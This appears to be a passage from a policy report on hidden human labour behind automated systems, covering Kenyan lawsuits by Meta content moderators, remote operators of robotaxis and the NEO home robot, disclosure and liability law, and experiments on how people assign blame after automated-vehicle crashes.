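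The objection had some force. The judge's orders extended every moderator's contract and barred Meta from replacing the moderators through Majorel unless they kept their jobs on the same or better terms. Majorel's lawyer told the appeal judges that the company had laid off more than 200 of its own staff as a result. Those workers had not caused the dispute, and they lost their jobs before a trial had decided any of the claims.

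Meta lost the other appeal, on whether it could be sued in Kenya. It argued that its companies were registered in Delaware and Ireland, did no business in Kenya and were not subject to the Kenyan constitution. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, replied that Facebook had millions of Kenyan users and that Meta paid Kenya's digital service tax. In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), Kenya's Court of Appeal refused to strike out either lawsuit because these were disputed facts that needed a trial.

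Meta therefore had to keep defending itself in Nairobi, but it could still win there on both points. AP reported that about 185 moderators were seeking $1.6 billion. Majorel's lawyer had told the appeal judges that each moderator was claiming a million Kenyan shillings, less than $8,000, so the two figures presumably cover different parts of the case.

### The medical evidence

When the appeal judges considered the interim orders, the lawyers argued over a single medical report. In 2021 a psychiatrist had diagnosed Lemma with insomnia and recommended day shifts. The report linked her illness to changing sleeping hours, so it is better evidence against Sama, which arranged the shifts, than against whoever supplied the videos.

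The moderators filed much stronger evidence in December 2024. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had assessed 144 of them and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in every one. About four-fifths of the cases were severe or extremely severe. Under DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, violent images can cause the disorder if a person has to watch them for work.

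Every person assessed received a diagnosis, but this does not show how often moderation causes illness, because they were already suing, they had volunteered for the assessment, and there was no comparison group. Some had also fled wars, so Meta and Sama can argue that the trauma came first. The moderators can reasonably reply that Sama recruited people who spoke Amharic and Tigrinya to review footage of a war in Ethiopia, so it was foreseeable that some of them would have lived through violence there and would be more easily harmed.

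A court can also recognise a moderator's illness as work-related without deciding who the real employer was. In January 2024 a court in Barcelona classed the mental illness of a moderator who worked for a Meta contractor as a work accident, which entitled him to better sickness benefits.

### The position in late 2026

More than four years after Motaung sued, no Kenyan court appears to have decided at trial whether Meta employed the moderators. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) describes the question as still open in November, when The Oversight Lab, a campaign group, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports that another 30 former moderators have sued Meta and Sama for roughly $28 million.

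In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing another Meta contract (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). The workers' lawsuit takes years, but a platform can end a contract in weeks, and a judgment against a contractor is worth less once its main customer has left.

A Spanish court may give an answer sooner. Telus, a Canadian company, dismissed 2,062 moderators in Barcelona in 2025 after Meta ended its contract, and the union FIST wants the court to cancel the dismissals. The union argues that the two companies formed a "corporate network". Meta's lawyer denied this and called the relationship "purely commercial", according to *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (The Straits Times, 2026). In November the Catalan High Court postponed its judgment until it could obtain Meta's agreements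 with the contractor, according to *La Justicia exige a Meta el contrato con la empresa* (Solé Altimira, 2026).

The Catalan judges are handling the missing contract between the companies better than Ongaya did. He had to infer the arrangement from the contract's absence, and the Court of Appeal then set aside his findings. A court that reads the contract first can compare what the companies agreed with what they did.

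### A settlement in California, and possible claims in Ghana

The largest known payment to moderators is the $52 million that Facebook agreed to pay in 2020 to settle *Scola v. Facebook*. Selena Scola, who worked at Facebook's California offices through a staffing firm, sued in 2018 after developing post-traumatic stress disorder. Her case became a class action for more than 10,000 moderators in four states. Facebook also agreed to improve counselling and viewing tools, without admitting wrongdoing.

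Every member of the class could claim at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim more. The fund averaged about $5,000 a person before legal costs, far below what the Kenyan claimants want. But the moderators got money within about three years, and they did not have to prove that Facebook employed them.

Scola's lawyers relied on a different theory. In California, an injured employee of a contractor generally can't sue the company that hired the contractor, because workers' compensation insurance already covers the injury. *Hooker v. Department of Transportation* (2002) makes an exception if the hiring company kept control over safety and used that control in a way that contributed to the injury. Facebook's viewing tools were an obvious basis for such a claim. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether the exception applied, and the case set no binding precedent.

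Lawyers said in April 2025 that they were preparing claims for moderators in Accra, Ghana, who reviewed Meta content for Majorel, the company that replaced Sama in Kenya. Heyworth's student policy report *Wellbeing in Crisis* treats Accra and Nairobi as the main African locations for this work. There seems to be no Ghanaian judgment yet.

### A contractor's remote robot operator

Suppose a company leases out home robots, and a remote worker takes over a robot's arms when it cannot finish a task. The worker is employed by a contractor in another country, as some of Waymo's agents in the Philippines are. The evidence from Nairobi suggests what a court would want to know in such a case.

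| Question | Moderators in Nairobi, on the 2023 evidence | Remote robot operator |
|---|---|---|
| Who hands out the work? | Meta's system | The robot company's software, when a robot needs help |
| Who controls the tools? | Meta | The robot company, except perhaps the headset and desk |
| Who sets speed and accuracy targets? | Meta | Either firm, depending on the contract |
| Who trains the worker? | Sama, using Meta's rules | Probably the contractor, using the robot company's manual |
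| Who pays? | Sama, partly according to Meta's scores | The contractor, perhaps with bonuses based on the robot's logs |
| Who hires, dismisses and sets shifts? | Sama | The contractor |

If the robot company scores every session and the scores determine pay, the operator's position is much like a Nairobi moderator's. The case that the robot company employs the operator would be weaker if the contractor served six robot makers, set its own targets and moved operators between those companies. Supplying the software is weak evidence of employment by itself, because a plumber does not become a customer's employee by using the customer's online booking system.

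Courts differ on how much weight to give control. Ongaya quoted a Kenyan tax decision, *Everret Aviation* (2013), in which the judge thought that control and integration into the business were no longer conclusive and looked to the documents and the method of payment. English courts have also narrowed *Muscat*. In *James v Greenwich* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that a judge should find an unwritten contract between an agency worker and the end user only if it is necessary to explain what they did. Majorel argued similarly in Kenya that there was nothing to explain because Sama admitted being the employer. That is a strong argument about the contract, but it does not address the claim that whoever controls a dangerous workplace should make it safe.

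A safety claim may matter more to a robot operator than their employment status. The operator could see a violent assault in a customer's kitchen, or develop an injury from hours in a headset. The robot company decides whether the operator can blur the picture, end the session or take a break, so it should be accountable for those decisions even if the contractor is the only employer.

### When the worker harms somebody else

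The moderators' lawsuits are about harm to the workers themselves. If the robot operator instead tipped a pan of boiling water over a visitor, the visitor would have no employment contract with anyone involved. A finding that the robot company owed the operator sick pay would not automatically make the company vicariously liable for the spill. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court refused to tie vicarious liability to the categories that employment law uses to protect workers.

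The older cases on borrowed workers offer a closer comparison. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver, who negligently injured a man. The hirers could tell the driver which loads to move, but not how to work the controls, so the harbour authority remained liable. Under the hire contract, the driver was the hirers' employee, but the House of Lords held that this did not decide who was liable to an injured third party.

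Under *Mersey Docks*, the contractor would be liable for the spill if the robot company only chose the task. That could change if the robot company, through its software, also told the operator how to grip the pan and how fast to move. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), the English Court of Appeal accepted that two firms could both be vicariously liable for one worker when each was entitled to control the work. This suits remote operation because the visitor would not need to find out which firm's instruction mattered.

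The visitor could also sue the robot company for its own negligence, and the workers' evidence would help. A target like the one Lemma described forces a fast pace, which harms the worker and makes mistakes more likely. A company that demanded such speed from someone holding boiling water would struggle to blame only the operator.

Another Kenyan lawsuit concerns harm to outsiders. In 2021 gunmen killed Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian chemistry professor, about three weeks after the first of several Facebook posts inciting violence against him. His son and two other petitioners allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hatred, so the case is mainly about software and does not depend on who employed the moderators. But the High Court accepted jurisdiction because Facebook had a review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners sued (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech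 in Ethiopia*). If a robot company sends its remote work to a contractor abroad, injured people may likewise be able to sue it there. The Meta case was due back in court on 12 November 2026, for argument over new evidence.

### Making the platform say what acted

In a case like the professor's, outsiders cannot tell whether software kept a post online, a moderator misjudged it, or nobody looked. European law now requires platforms to disclose some of this information, but mainly when they remove or restrict a post.

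Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation on online services, requires a hosting service to give users reasons when it restricts their content or accounts. The service must state the facts and the rule behind the decision and explain how to challenge it. Where relevant, it must also say whether it used automated means to find the content or to make the decision. Software and people can share this work. For example, software may flag a photograph that a moderator then removes, or a person may report a post that software removes.

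The platform bears the duty whether its software, its own staff or a contractor's moderator made the decision. Under Article 20, larger platforms must also let users complain, and may not decide those complaints by automated means alone.

Article 24 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to send their statements of reasons for moderation decisions to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Each entry has a yes-or-no field for automated detection and another for whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

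Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database*, counted 353 million entries from eight large social media platforms in the database's first 100 days, about 3.5 million a day. Drolsbach and Pröllochs, in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, examined 156 million entries from two months of late 2023. Platforms reported that they had detected and decided most cases by automated means, except X, formerly Twitter, which reported using no automation, although its own transparency report described automated moderation. Trujillo and colleagues found more inconsistencies in X's entries than in any other platform's.

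The database depends on what platforms choose to report, much as American crash data depends on what Tesla reports. The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, but someone must first detect the false entry. Platforms must leave out personal data, so researchers can rarely compare an entry with the original post.

"Partially automated" is also too broad to show who was responsible. It could describe either a moderator who studied a video for ten minutes or one who had 29 seconds and accepted the software's suggestion. The entry does not name the contractor or record how long the moderator spent on the video. If robotaxi companies used the same three categories, Waymo's car in Austin would count as partially automated, and so would any trip on which an adviser gave a correct answer.

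The database's most serious gap is that it covers only restrictions. If a platform receives a complaint about a threatening post and leaves it up, Article 16 requires it to tell the person who complained what it decided and whether it used automated means, but the decision is not entered in the database. The posts about Meareg Amare would have had no entries there while they stayed online. A similar rule for robots would need to cover inaction by the machine or its remote worker, because failing to stop can injure someone as badly as a wrong movement.

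## What riders and buyers are told about remote staff

People who ride in a robotaxi or buy a home robot can see that software is involved but not that people are. Europe has a disclosure rule for the opposite case, under which a social media platform that removes a post must tell its author whether software took part in the decision. Not knowing about remote staff affects accountability as well as privacy. An injured rider who has never heard of remote assistants won't ask for the log of what an assistant answered. A guest who thinks a home robot runs on software alone will talk in front of it as though nobody were listening.

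### What seven companies told a senator

On 3 February 2026 Senator Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. A day later, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that some of its agents worked in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

The companies had not hidden that they used remote staff. Interiano (2026) pointed out to Markey in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, had discussed remote assistance publicly since 2019. Waymo and Zoox had published explanations and videos. But nobody outside the companies knew how much the vehicles depended on remote staff, and the inquiry did not change that because all seven companies refused to say how often their staff step in.

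Waymo argued that a raw count of requests for remote help would mislead, because its software resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said that companies measure requests differently, so their figures aren't comparable. Both objections are reasonable, but Waymo could address the first by publishing how many answers its cars acted on per million miles, and a regulator could address the second by defining the measure for everyone. Waymo also said that the number of requests would show competitors how its engineering was progressing, which is probably true.

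Motional disclosed a little more than the others. In 2022, about 90% of its remote sessions were to get around unusual stationary obstacles, and that share has since fallen to about 6%. Because these figures are shares of sessions, they do not show whether staff step in less often than before.

Waymo listed its ratio of agents to vehicles among its trade secrets in a letter that also gives about 70 agents on duty at any time and a fleet of over 3,000. That is roughly 43 cars per agent, or fewer if many are parked or charging. The agents don't watch the cars, so the ratio mostly affects how long a car waits for an answer and how hurried the agent is.

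Markey also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote staff had played a part. Motional said it had had none. Waymo declined to answer, citing confidentiality, five weeks after the school bus incident in Austin. It could fairly argue that the incident was neither a crash nor a near miss, because nobody came close to injury. Tesla had less excuse for leaving the question unanswered on 26 March, because remote drivers had already crashed two of its cars in Austin. The public learned the details of those crashes only in May.

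Only Tesla reported that its staff ever drive the cars. According to Tesla's letter, a remote operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, after trying everything else, and the car limits remote driving to 10 mph. The two Austin crashes happened close to that limit, at about 8 and 9 mph. Tesla calls remote driving a last resort but doesn't say how often it happens.

The companies also differ in what their staff can learn about riders, and a rider could not guess these differences from the outside of the car. Motional's agents have no access to cabin cameras or microphones. Waymo's agents check whether a car is occupied or clean, which presumably involves looking inside. Tesla's agents can talk to riders who ask for help.

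### Delay, distance and licences

The clearest new figures are for latency, the time a picture or message takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote worker. The table combines the companies' letters with follow-up answers that Senator Edward J. Markey's office collected. A car at 35 mph travels about 15.6 metres a second.

| Company | One-way delay | Distance at 35 mph | Where the staff work |
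|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | 2.3 m | Arizona and Michigan |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 ms (median) | 3.9 m | Philippines |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | 1.6–2.2 m; 7.8 m | Michigan |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 3.1 m | United States |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | 4.7 m; 1.3 m | Las Vegas |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | 5.2 m | United States |
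| Aurora | Not given | | Texas and Pennsylvania |
| Tesla | Not given | | Texas and California |

The distance in the table is how far the car has moved by the time a remote driver sees the picture. The driver's correction then takes time to reach the car. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The delay figure therefore matters most for Tesla, which did not supply one. At Tesla's 10 mph limit, a car moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

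Delay matters much less when a remote agent advises a stopped car, because the car covers no distance while it waits. A quarter-second delay is also minor next to the several seconds the agent may need to take in the scene. But the scene can change in that time. A cyclist riding at 15 mph moves 1.7 metres in 250 milliseconds and 20 metres in three seconds. The car must therefore check the road with its own sensors just before it moves off, which it can do however old the agent's picture was.

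As in Austin, that check does not help when the answer is about something the car cannot assess. If an agent says a traffic light is green and the light changes a second later, the car may not detect the change.

Some cars are still moving when they request remote help. Waymo's software keeps driving during a request, and a car at 35 mph travels 47 metres in the three seconds an agent might need to respond.

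Markey's staff present the longer delay to the Philippines as a serious risk. It adds 100 milliseconds each way, during which a car at 35 mph travels 1.6 metres, but the exchange lasts seconds. Waymo replied that the route through the network matters more than physical distance, since its American centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. The overseas connection is still slower, but the difference is small when remote staff are giving advice.

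The other complaint about the Philippines concerns driving licences. Half of Waymo's agents work there and need a Philippine licence, not an American one, although Waymo says it trains them in local road rules. The other companies require an American licence, except that Motional employs a few people who cannot get one because of a physical disability. Markey's staff call the Philippine arrangement an unprecedented safety risk. A licence is some evidence that a person knows the rules of the road, but poor evidence that they can interpret a video clip in a few seconds. The agent who gave the wrong answer in the Austin incident was in Michigan, not the Philippines. Waymo measures how often its agents are correct, so it could settle much of this argument by publishing error rates for each centre.

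### What has followed

On 31 March, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' use of remote staff. He conceded that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. NHTSA does not appear to have opened the industry-wide investigation he wanted, though its query about incidents involving Waymo vehicles and school buses may cover the remote agents' role.

Markey also promised a bill that would set reporting requirements and standards for where remote staff work, how long the delay may be and what qualifications they need (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The blogger Donnelly describes proposed legislation that would limit how many vehicles one person can oversee and require remote staff to work in the United States and hold a local licence. Without an exception, the licence rule would exclude Motional's disabled staff. A separate Markey bill,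 the AV Safety Data Act, would expand public reporting on where automated driving falls short, according to his office. No such bill appears to have become law.

*US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that federal officials are also drafting safety requirements for how automated cars behave on the road. These rules could easily leave out the remote staff who advise the cars. For now, California's new reports on immobilised cars are likely to include more information about remote staff than anything federal law requires.

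### NEO, a home robot with remote operators

Remote staff for robotaxis mostly see public streets, but those for NEO, a humanoid robot sold by 1X Technologies of Palo Alto, California, see the inside of a customer's home. NEO is 5 feet 6 inches tall, weighs 66 pounds and can lift 154 pounds. Early buyers pay $20,000, and 1X also offers a subscription at $499 a month.

1X's product page, *NEO*, describes the robot as working autonomously "by default". If NEO does not know how to do a chore, the owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to supervise it remotely while it learns. The launch statement, *1X NEO Home Robot Order Today* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), describes the Expert as guiding the robot. "Supervise" and "guide" suggest something like Waymo's remote assistance, but Fortune (2025) reported an arrangement closer to remote driving, in which customers book cleaning sessions in an app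 and a remote operator does the chores.

Bernt Børnich, 1X's founder and chief executive, admitted that human operators would do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. A buyer who read only the product page would probably expect the robot to do most of it on its own.

Owners can use the app to set time windows in which operators may take control, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*, and 1X says an operator cannot take over without the owner's approval. Owners can also mark rooms such as bedrooms and bathrooms as no-go zones, which the robot will not enter under remote control. 1X promises to blur people in the video the operator sees.

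These protections are useful but limited. A robot in the hall can see into a bedroom if the door is open. Blurring a face does not disguise a voice or hide a prescription on the kitchen counter. Blurring whole figures would protect privacy better, but an operator guiding a robot with a hot pan needs to see exactly where a toddler is. Børnich has acknowledged that a security breach is always possible.

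It is less clear how anyone in the room would know that an operator was connected. 1X says the lit rings around NEO's ears communicate its "state and status", giving battery and attention as examples, but this description does not mention an operator. Even with a signal for remote control, a babysitter could not tell whether the person behind the cameras was a stranger at 1X or the child's parent, because owners can also pilot NEO with a phone and a virtual-reality headset.

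1X's competitors disclose no more in their advertising than 1X does. On 28 October 2026, Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from several robot makers. Three, all from the company Figure, were labelled autonomous, one had a partial label and five had none. The site did not check the label on the tenth, from 1X. None of the ten videos indicated when a person was steering. The robots in the unlabelled videos may have been acting by themselves, so this does not prove concealment, but customers have no way to tell.

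### If NEO hurts somebody

Anyone who puts down the $200 deposit for a NEO accepts 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), which limit 1X's total liability to the amount of the deposit, "including negligence", as far as the law allows. Under a literal reading, a buyer whose wrist the robot breaks could recover at most $200.

American courts generally refuse to enforce a seller's limit on liability when a defective product injures a consumer. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which most states have adopted, limiting damages for injuries from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable. 1X's current terms are also mainly about the waiting list. The separate Terms of Sale, which 1X will present at the time of purchase, will matter much more once a robot has arrived. Buyers can cancel for a full refund until 14 days after 1X invites them to order, so they risk at most $200 by joining the queue before they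 can read the Terms of Sale.

The clause may still do some harm, because a person who believes it may never consult a lawyer. Another clause says the website's descriptions are only a general illustration and not a warranty. A buyer who found that remote staff were doing most of the chores would therefore struggle to sue for breach of a promise of autonomy, though consumer protection law may help.

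None of this binds a guest, who has signed nothing and could still sue 1X for negligence or a defective product. The owner might also be liable, for example for scheduling a session in a room full of small children. In the European Union, where 1X may start selling NEO in 2027, the new product liability directive bars producers from limiting their liability by contract.

No injury involving NEO seems to have become public, but this is weak evidence of safety because so few of the robots are in homes. OODA Loop's *1X NEO* reported that 1X planned its first deliveries to private American customers by the end of 2026. Contrary Research's *1X* says the company "has started initial consumer deployments". Both could be right if one was written earlier, or if the first homes were trials. Jang and colleagues gave 2027 as the start of deliveries in other countries.

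### What guests are told

Guests are likely to meet NEO at the front door, because answering it is one of the first jobs 1X advertises. They have not used the app, chosen the no-go zones or agreed to the remote session. They seem to depend on the owner to tell them that a person may be watching.

1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers visitors to the company's website, including their payment details and cookies. It does not mention the robot's cameras, remote operators or guests. Buyers who accept the pre-order terms also confirm that they have read this policy and consent to it, but this is not meaningful consent to a remote operator controlling a robot in their home. 1X may ask for that consent later, at the sale or in the app.

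The problem may soon extend to devices that don't walk around. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, November 2026) describes a NEO head without a body that could sit on a mantelpiece and control the home. A visitor might well ask a walking robot who is driving it, but would be less likely to ask a head on a shelf.

Two Chicago residents brought class actions against Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics, alleging that the companies' delivery robots scanned customers' faces and hands without consent, according to *Delivery robots need consent and trust, not only cameras* (Neely, 2026). One suit alleges that remote operators could watch the deliveries and the scanning live. Both companies deny the claims and say the data are for navigation. No court has tested the allegations.

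### Human work sold as AI

1X tells its customers about its remote staff, whom it calls Experts. American authorities have accused two companies of passing off people's work as software, and brought both cases under investor protection law.

Nate was a shopping app that promised one-tap purchases from any online shop. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They allege that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that the app's AI completed purchases without human help except in unusual cases. According to the indictment, the automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines typed in the orders. Prosecutors also allege that he hid the true rate from most of Nate's staff. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought a parallel civil case. The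 company ran out of money in 2023, and its investors lost nearly everything. Each charge carries up to 20 years in prison. The criminal case does not seem to have reached a verdict.

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system that took orders at drive-through windows. In a final order issued in January 2025, the SEC found that the company had claimed to eliminate human order-taking although the vast majority of orders needed a person to step in. The SEC also found that for a time Presto had not disclosed that the speech technology belonged to another company. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed not to break the law again. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances.

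In both cases the hidden workers mattered legally because they changed the costs investors could expect. Software that replaces people becomes cheaper per order as a company grows, but a call centre does not, so investors had funded a different kind of business from the one they thought they were funding. Nate's customers, by contrast, mostly received what they had ordered, and diners do not lose money when a person in another country hears their order.

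A worker who typed in a purchase for Nate presumably saw what the customer was buying and where it was going. Customers who thought only software was involved could not take that into account, and neither case was brought on their behalf. If a robot maker does not sell shares to the public and its investors know about the operators, securities law may not protect its customers at all.

### Does any rule require notice of a hidden human?

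The Federal Trade Commission enforces the main American law against deceiving consumers. Under its long-standing test, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. An omission usually breaks this rule only when it makes something else the company said misleading. Accurate small print doesn't make a misleading advertisement legal.

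A robotaxi company can accurately call its cars "fully autonomous" in the engineers' sense if the software does all the driving, as Waymo says its software does. An ordinary rider may take the phrase to mean that no human is involved, and might care if that is wrong. But Waymo has publicly explained what its remote staff do, so the FTC would have a hard case. The case would be stronger against a home robot advertised as autonomous by default if people do most of its chores. 1X would argue that it describes Expert Mode on the same page. A buyer would learn from that description that operators exist, but not that they will do most of the work at first.

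In 2023 the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's doorbell and camera company, of giving employees and contractors far too much access to private videos from customers' homes, and of failing to tell customers properly that people would review the recordings. Ring paid $5.8 million to settle. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, but most states have similar laws that let them. They would normally recover only the price of the product, which would be little help to someone it had injured.

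State privacy laws can protect guests as well as buyers. In California, it is generally illegal to use an electronic device to listen in on a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone taking part. If a NEO operator heard two guests talking privately, the owner's approval in the app would not count as the guests' consent. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects scans of a person's face or hands, which is why the delivery robot lawsuits are there. The California law could apply to Waymo's agents only if they can hear the cabin, and neither law applies to someone who only looks at a road.

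The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further. A company that collects personal data must tell people who it is, why it wants the data, which kinds of recipient will see them and whether they will leave the EU. A contractor watching video counts as a recipient. The exemption for household activities may cover a robot's owner but not the robot company. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company using body cameras on ticket inspectors in Stockholm was collecting data directly from the people filmed, so it had to inform them when it filmed them. A robot that films a guest at the door seems similar. Even so, a notice that "service providers" receive video would probably satisfy much of the GDPR without making clear that a person is watching live.

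Article 50 of the EU AI Act is the most direct law on disclosure, but it requires companies to disclose AI rather than remote human staff. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction starts, unless it is obvious. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The EU changed the Act's timetable in 2026, mainly to postpone the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The only change for Article 50 gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking synthetic content.

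Article 50 requires companies to disclose a machine that might pass for a person, but it does not require them to say when a person is controlling what looks like an autonomous machine. Its exception for obvious cases could also be applied wrongly to NEO. A guest who sees a humanoid robot will think it obvious that software is in charge, even during an Expert session, when a remote operator is controlling it. If the operator could also speak through the robot, a notice that "you are talking to an AI" would be false while they did so.

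No general rule seems to require a company to tell people that a human is doing a machine's work. Privacy law often requires a similar disclosure, but only because the worker can see or hear someone. The European rule on moderation decisions covers both software and people, and a rule for robots could do the same by requiring companies to say who was controlling the machine.

### When to tell people, and how much

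Before a sale, a buyer needs to know which tasks remote staff do and roughly how often, where they work and who employs them, what they can see and hear, and whether the company accepts liability for their mistakes. Trade secrecy is a reasonable objection to publishing a detailed breakdown of a robotaxi fleet's requests for help, but not to telling someone buying a home robot roughly how much of the work remote staff do. That buyer has to know whether $20,000 buys a robot that does the dishes itself or one that a stranger controls to do them. A regulator could require every robotaxi company to report the same measure at the same time, so that no American company would lose ground to another. Waymo's worry about Chinese competitors would remain, but publishing ranges instead of exact figures would reduce it.

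One danger of telling people more before they buy is that a company may later argue that an injured customer knew the risks. A buyer who knows that a remote operator may cook dinner has not agreed to that operator being careless, and lawmakers who require these notices should say so in the law.

Once the machine is in use, the best notice depends on what the remote worker is doing. If a robotaxi announced every request for assistance, riders would hear mostly about questions the car had already resolved and would soon ignore the announcements. It makes more sense to notify riders only when a remote driver takes control or an agent looks into or listens to the cabin. Tesla's riders should be told when a remote driver takes control, so that they can pay attention to the road and ask to get out.

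A home robot should give notice the whole time anyone is connected remotely. A light is the cheapest method, but it should be wired to the video link so that the software cannot send pictures with the light off. Some laptop makers wire their webcam lights this way. Guests won't know what the light means, so the robot should also say in plain words that a remote operator has joined. Anyone in the room should be able to end the session, not only the owner with the app. That would interrupt some chores, which seems acceptable.

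Announcing that a robot is under remote control may expose its operator to insults or threats. In an opinion article, The Robot Report argued that 1X should disclose when its robots are remotely controlled and also protect the operators' anonymity. The company can do both by having the robot announce the operator's role but not their name. The operator should also be able to end the session.

After an injury, the victim should learn whether a remote worker was connected, what that worker did, who employed them and which records exist. The three objections to disclosure are not strong here. Injuries are too rare for people to tire of the notices, courts routinely protect trade secrets, and the worker's name can be given to the regulator and the court without being released to the press.

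Some companies already keep records that a victim would need. Aurora records every session and links it to the specialist's user ID, and May Mobility records its agents' screens during their shifts. But May Mobility does not keep the raw data it streams to an agent after the session ends, and it permanently deletes its logs when their retention periods expire. A victim notified after that would learn only that a record had once existed, so the duty to inform victims should come with a duty to preserve the records.

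## Experiments on blame and measures of human responsibility

When a system injures someone while a remote worker is connected, somebody must decide how much of the harm the worker caused and how much the software caused. Jurors, regulators and newspaper readers decide this partly by intuition. Psychologists have measured those intuitions, and two engineers have proposed a formula for the human share. Other experiments test how well people can do this remote work, which limits how much care anyone can fairly expect of them.

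### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

The best-known experiments are in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020). Participants read short stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. Each car with shared control has a main driver and a second driver, whose job is to watch and correct the main driver's mistakes. Either can be a person or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and, in the first three studies, how much each had caused the death.

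In one type of story, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver swerves into the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed whoever swerved, whether person or machine. In the other type, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the second driver does nothing, so both make a mistake. Participants in all five studies blamed the person more than the machine in these stories.

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame on the person, in points out of 100 |
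|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 online workers | Short story | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 online workers | Short story | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 online workers | Story with a choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 online workers | Mock news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 people, representative of the US population | Mock news article | 2.6 |

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the average scores from the first study. When two machines shared the driving and both failed, each scored about 68. A machine that shared the driving with a person scored only 57 as main driver and 53 as second driver. People's scores showed no similar drop, at about 74 when they drove with another person and between 73 and 78 when they drove with a machine. Participants rated people and machines as equally competent, so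 low expectations of the machine do not explain the difference.

The fifth study deserves the most weight because it alone used a nationally representative sample, and it found a gap of only 2.6 points. Awad and Levine expect juries to be biased towards clearing manufacturers and suggest that federal law should set the safety standards instead, but such a small gap is weak support for that.

A small bias could still matter where the law sets a threshold. In the fifth study, the ratings work out to roughly 66 for a machine doing the main driving and 70 for the person supervising it, or 49% and 51% when scaled to add up to 100%. In Texas, where a defendant generally owes all the damages only if its share exceeds 50%, the machine's maker would narrowly avoid owing the full amount. Jurors do not calculate shares this way, so the example shows only how small a bias could change whether the maker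 owes all the damages.

The Austin school bus case resembles the first type of story more than the second, because the car had stopped correctly and a person's answer set it moving. In the earlier paper's first study, a person who wrongly overrode a machine scored 87, and the machine scored 16. Those participants might well have blamed Waymo's adviser heavily too. But the person in the story watched the road throughout and swerved the car. The adviser only answered one question, and the software drove past the bus.

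### Later experiments

Later studies disagree about whether people blame machines less than humans. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies and found that participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine. In the third study, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was human.

*Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* compares automated cars with human drivers in separate but otherwise identical accidents. Participants blamed the automated car more in five of six scenarios. This is compatible with Awad and Levine's results if people blame a car more when it drives alone than when there is a person to share the blame. A company would then benefit from keeping a person nearby, and that person could end up in Elish's moral crumple zone.

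People also hold others responsible for crashes they could not control. *Not in Control, but Liable?*, which covers seven experiments with 2,668 participants, found that people held robotaxi passengers more responsible than passengers in conventional taxis, although neither could steer. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, 250 participants judged crashes in which the car suddenly needed its driver to take over. They blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that automation had made the crash harder to avoid. People may therefore still blame a remote operator who had only seconds to react.

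*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a preliminary survey of fire service staff, cites a study in which people held the human less responsible as automation increased, partly because the human seemed to have less control. It also cites a study in which people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash caused by an automated car than for one caused by a human driver.

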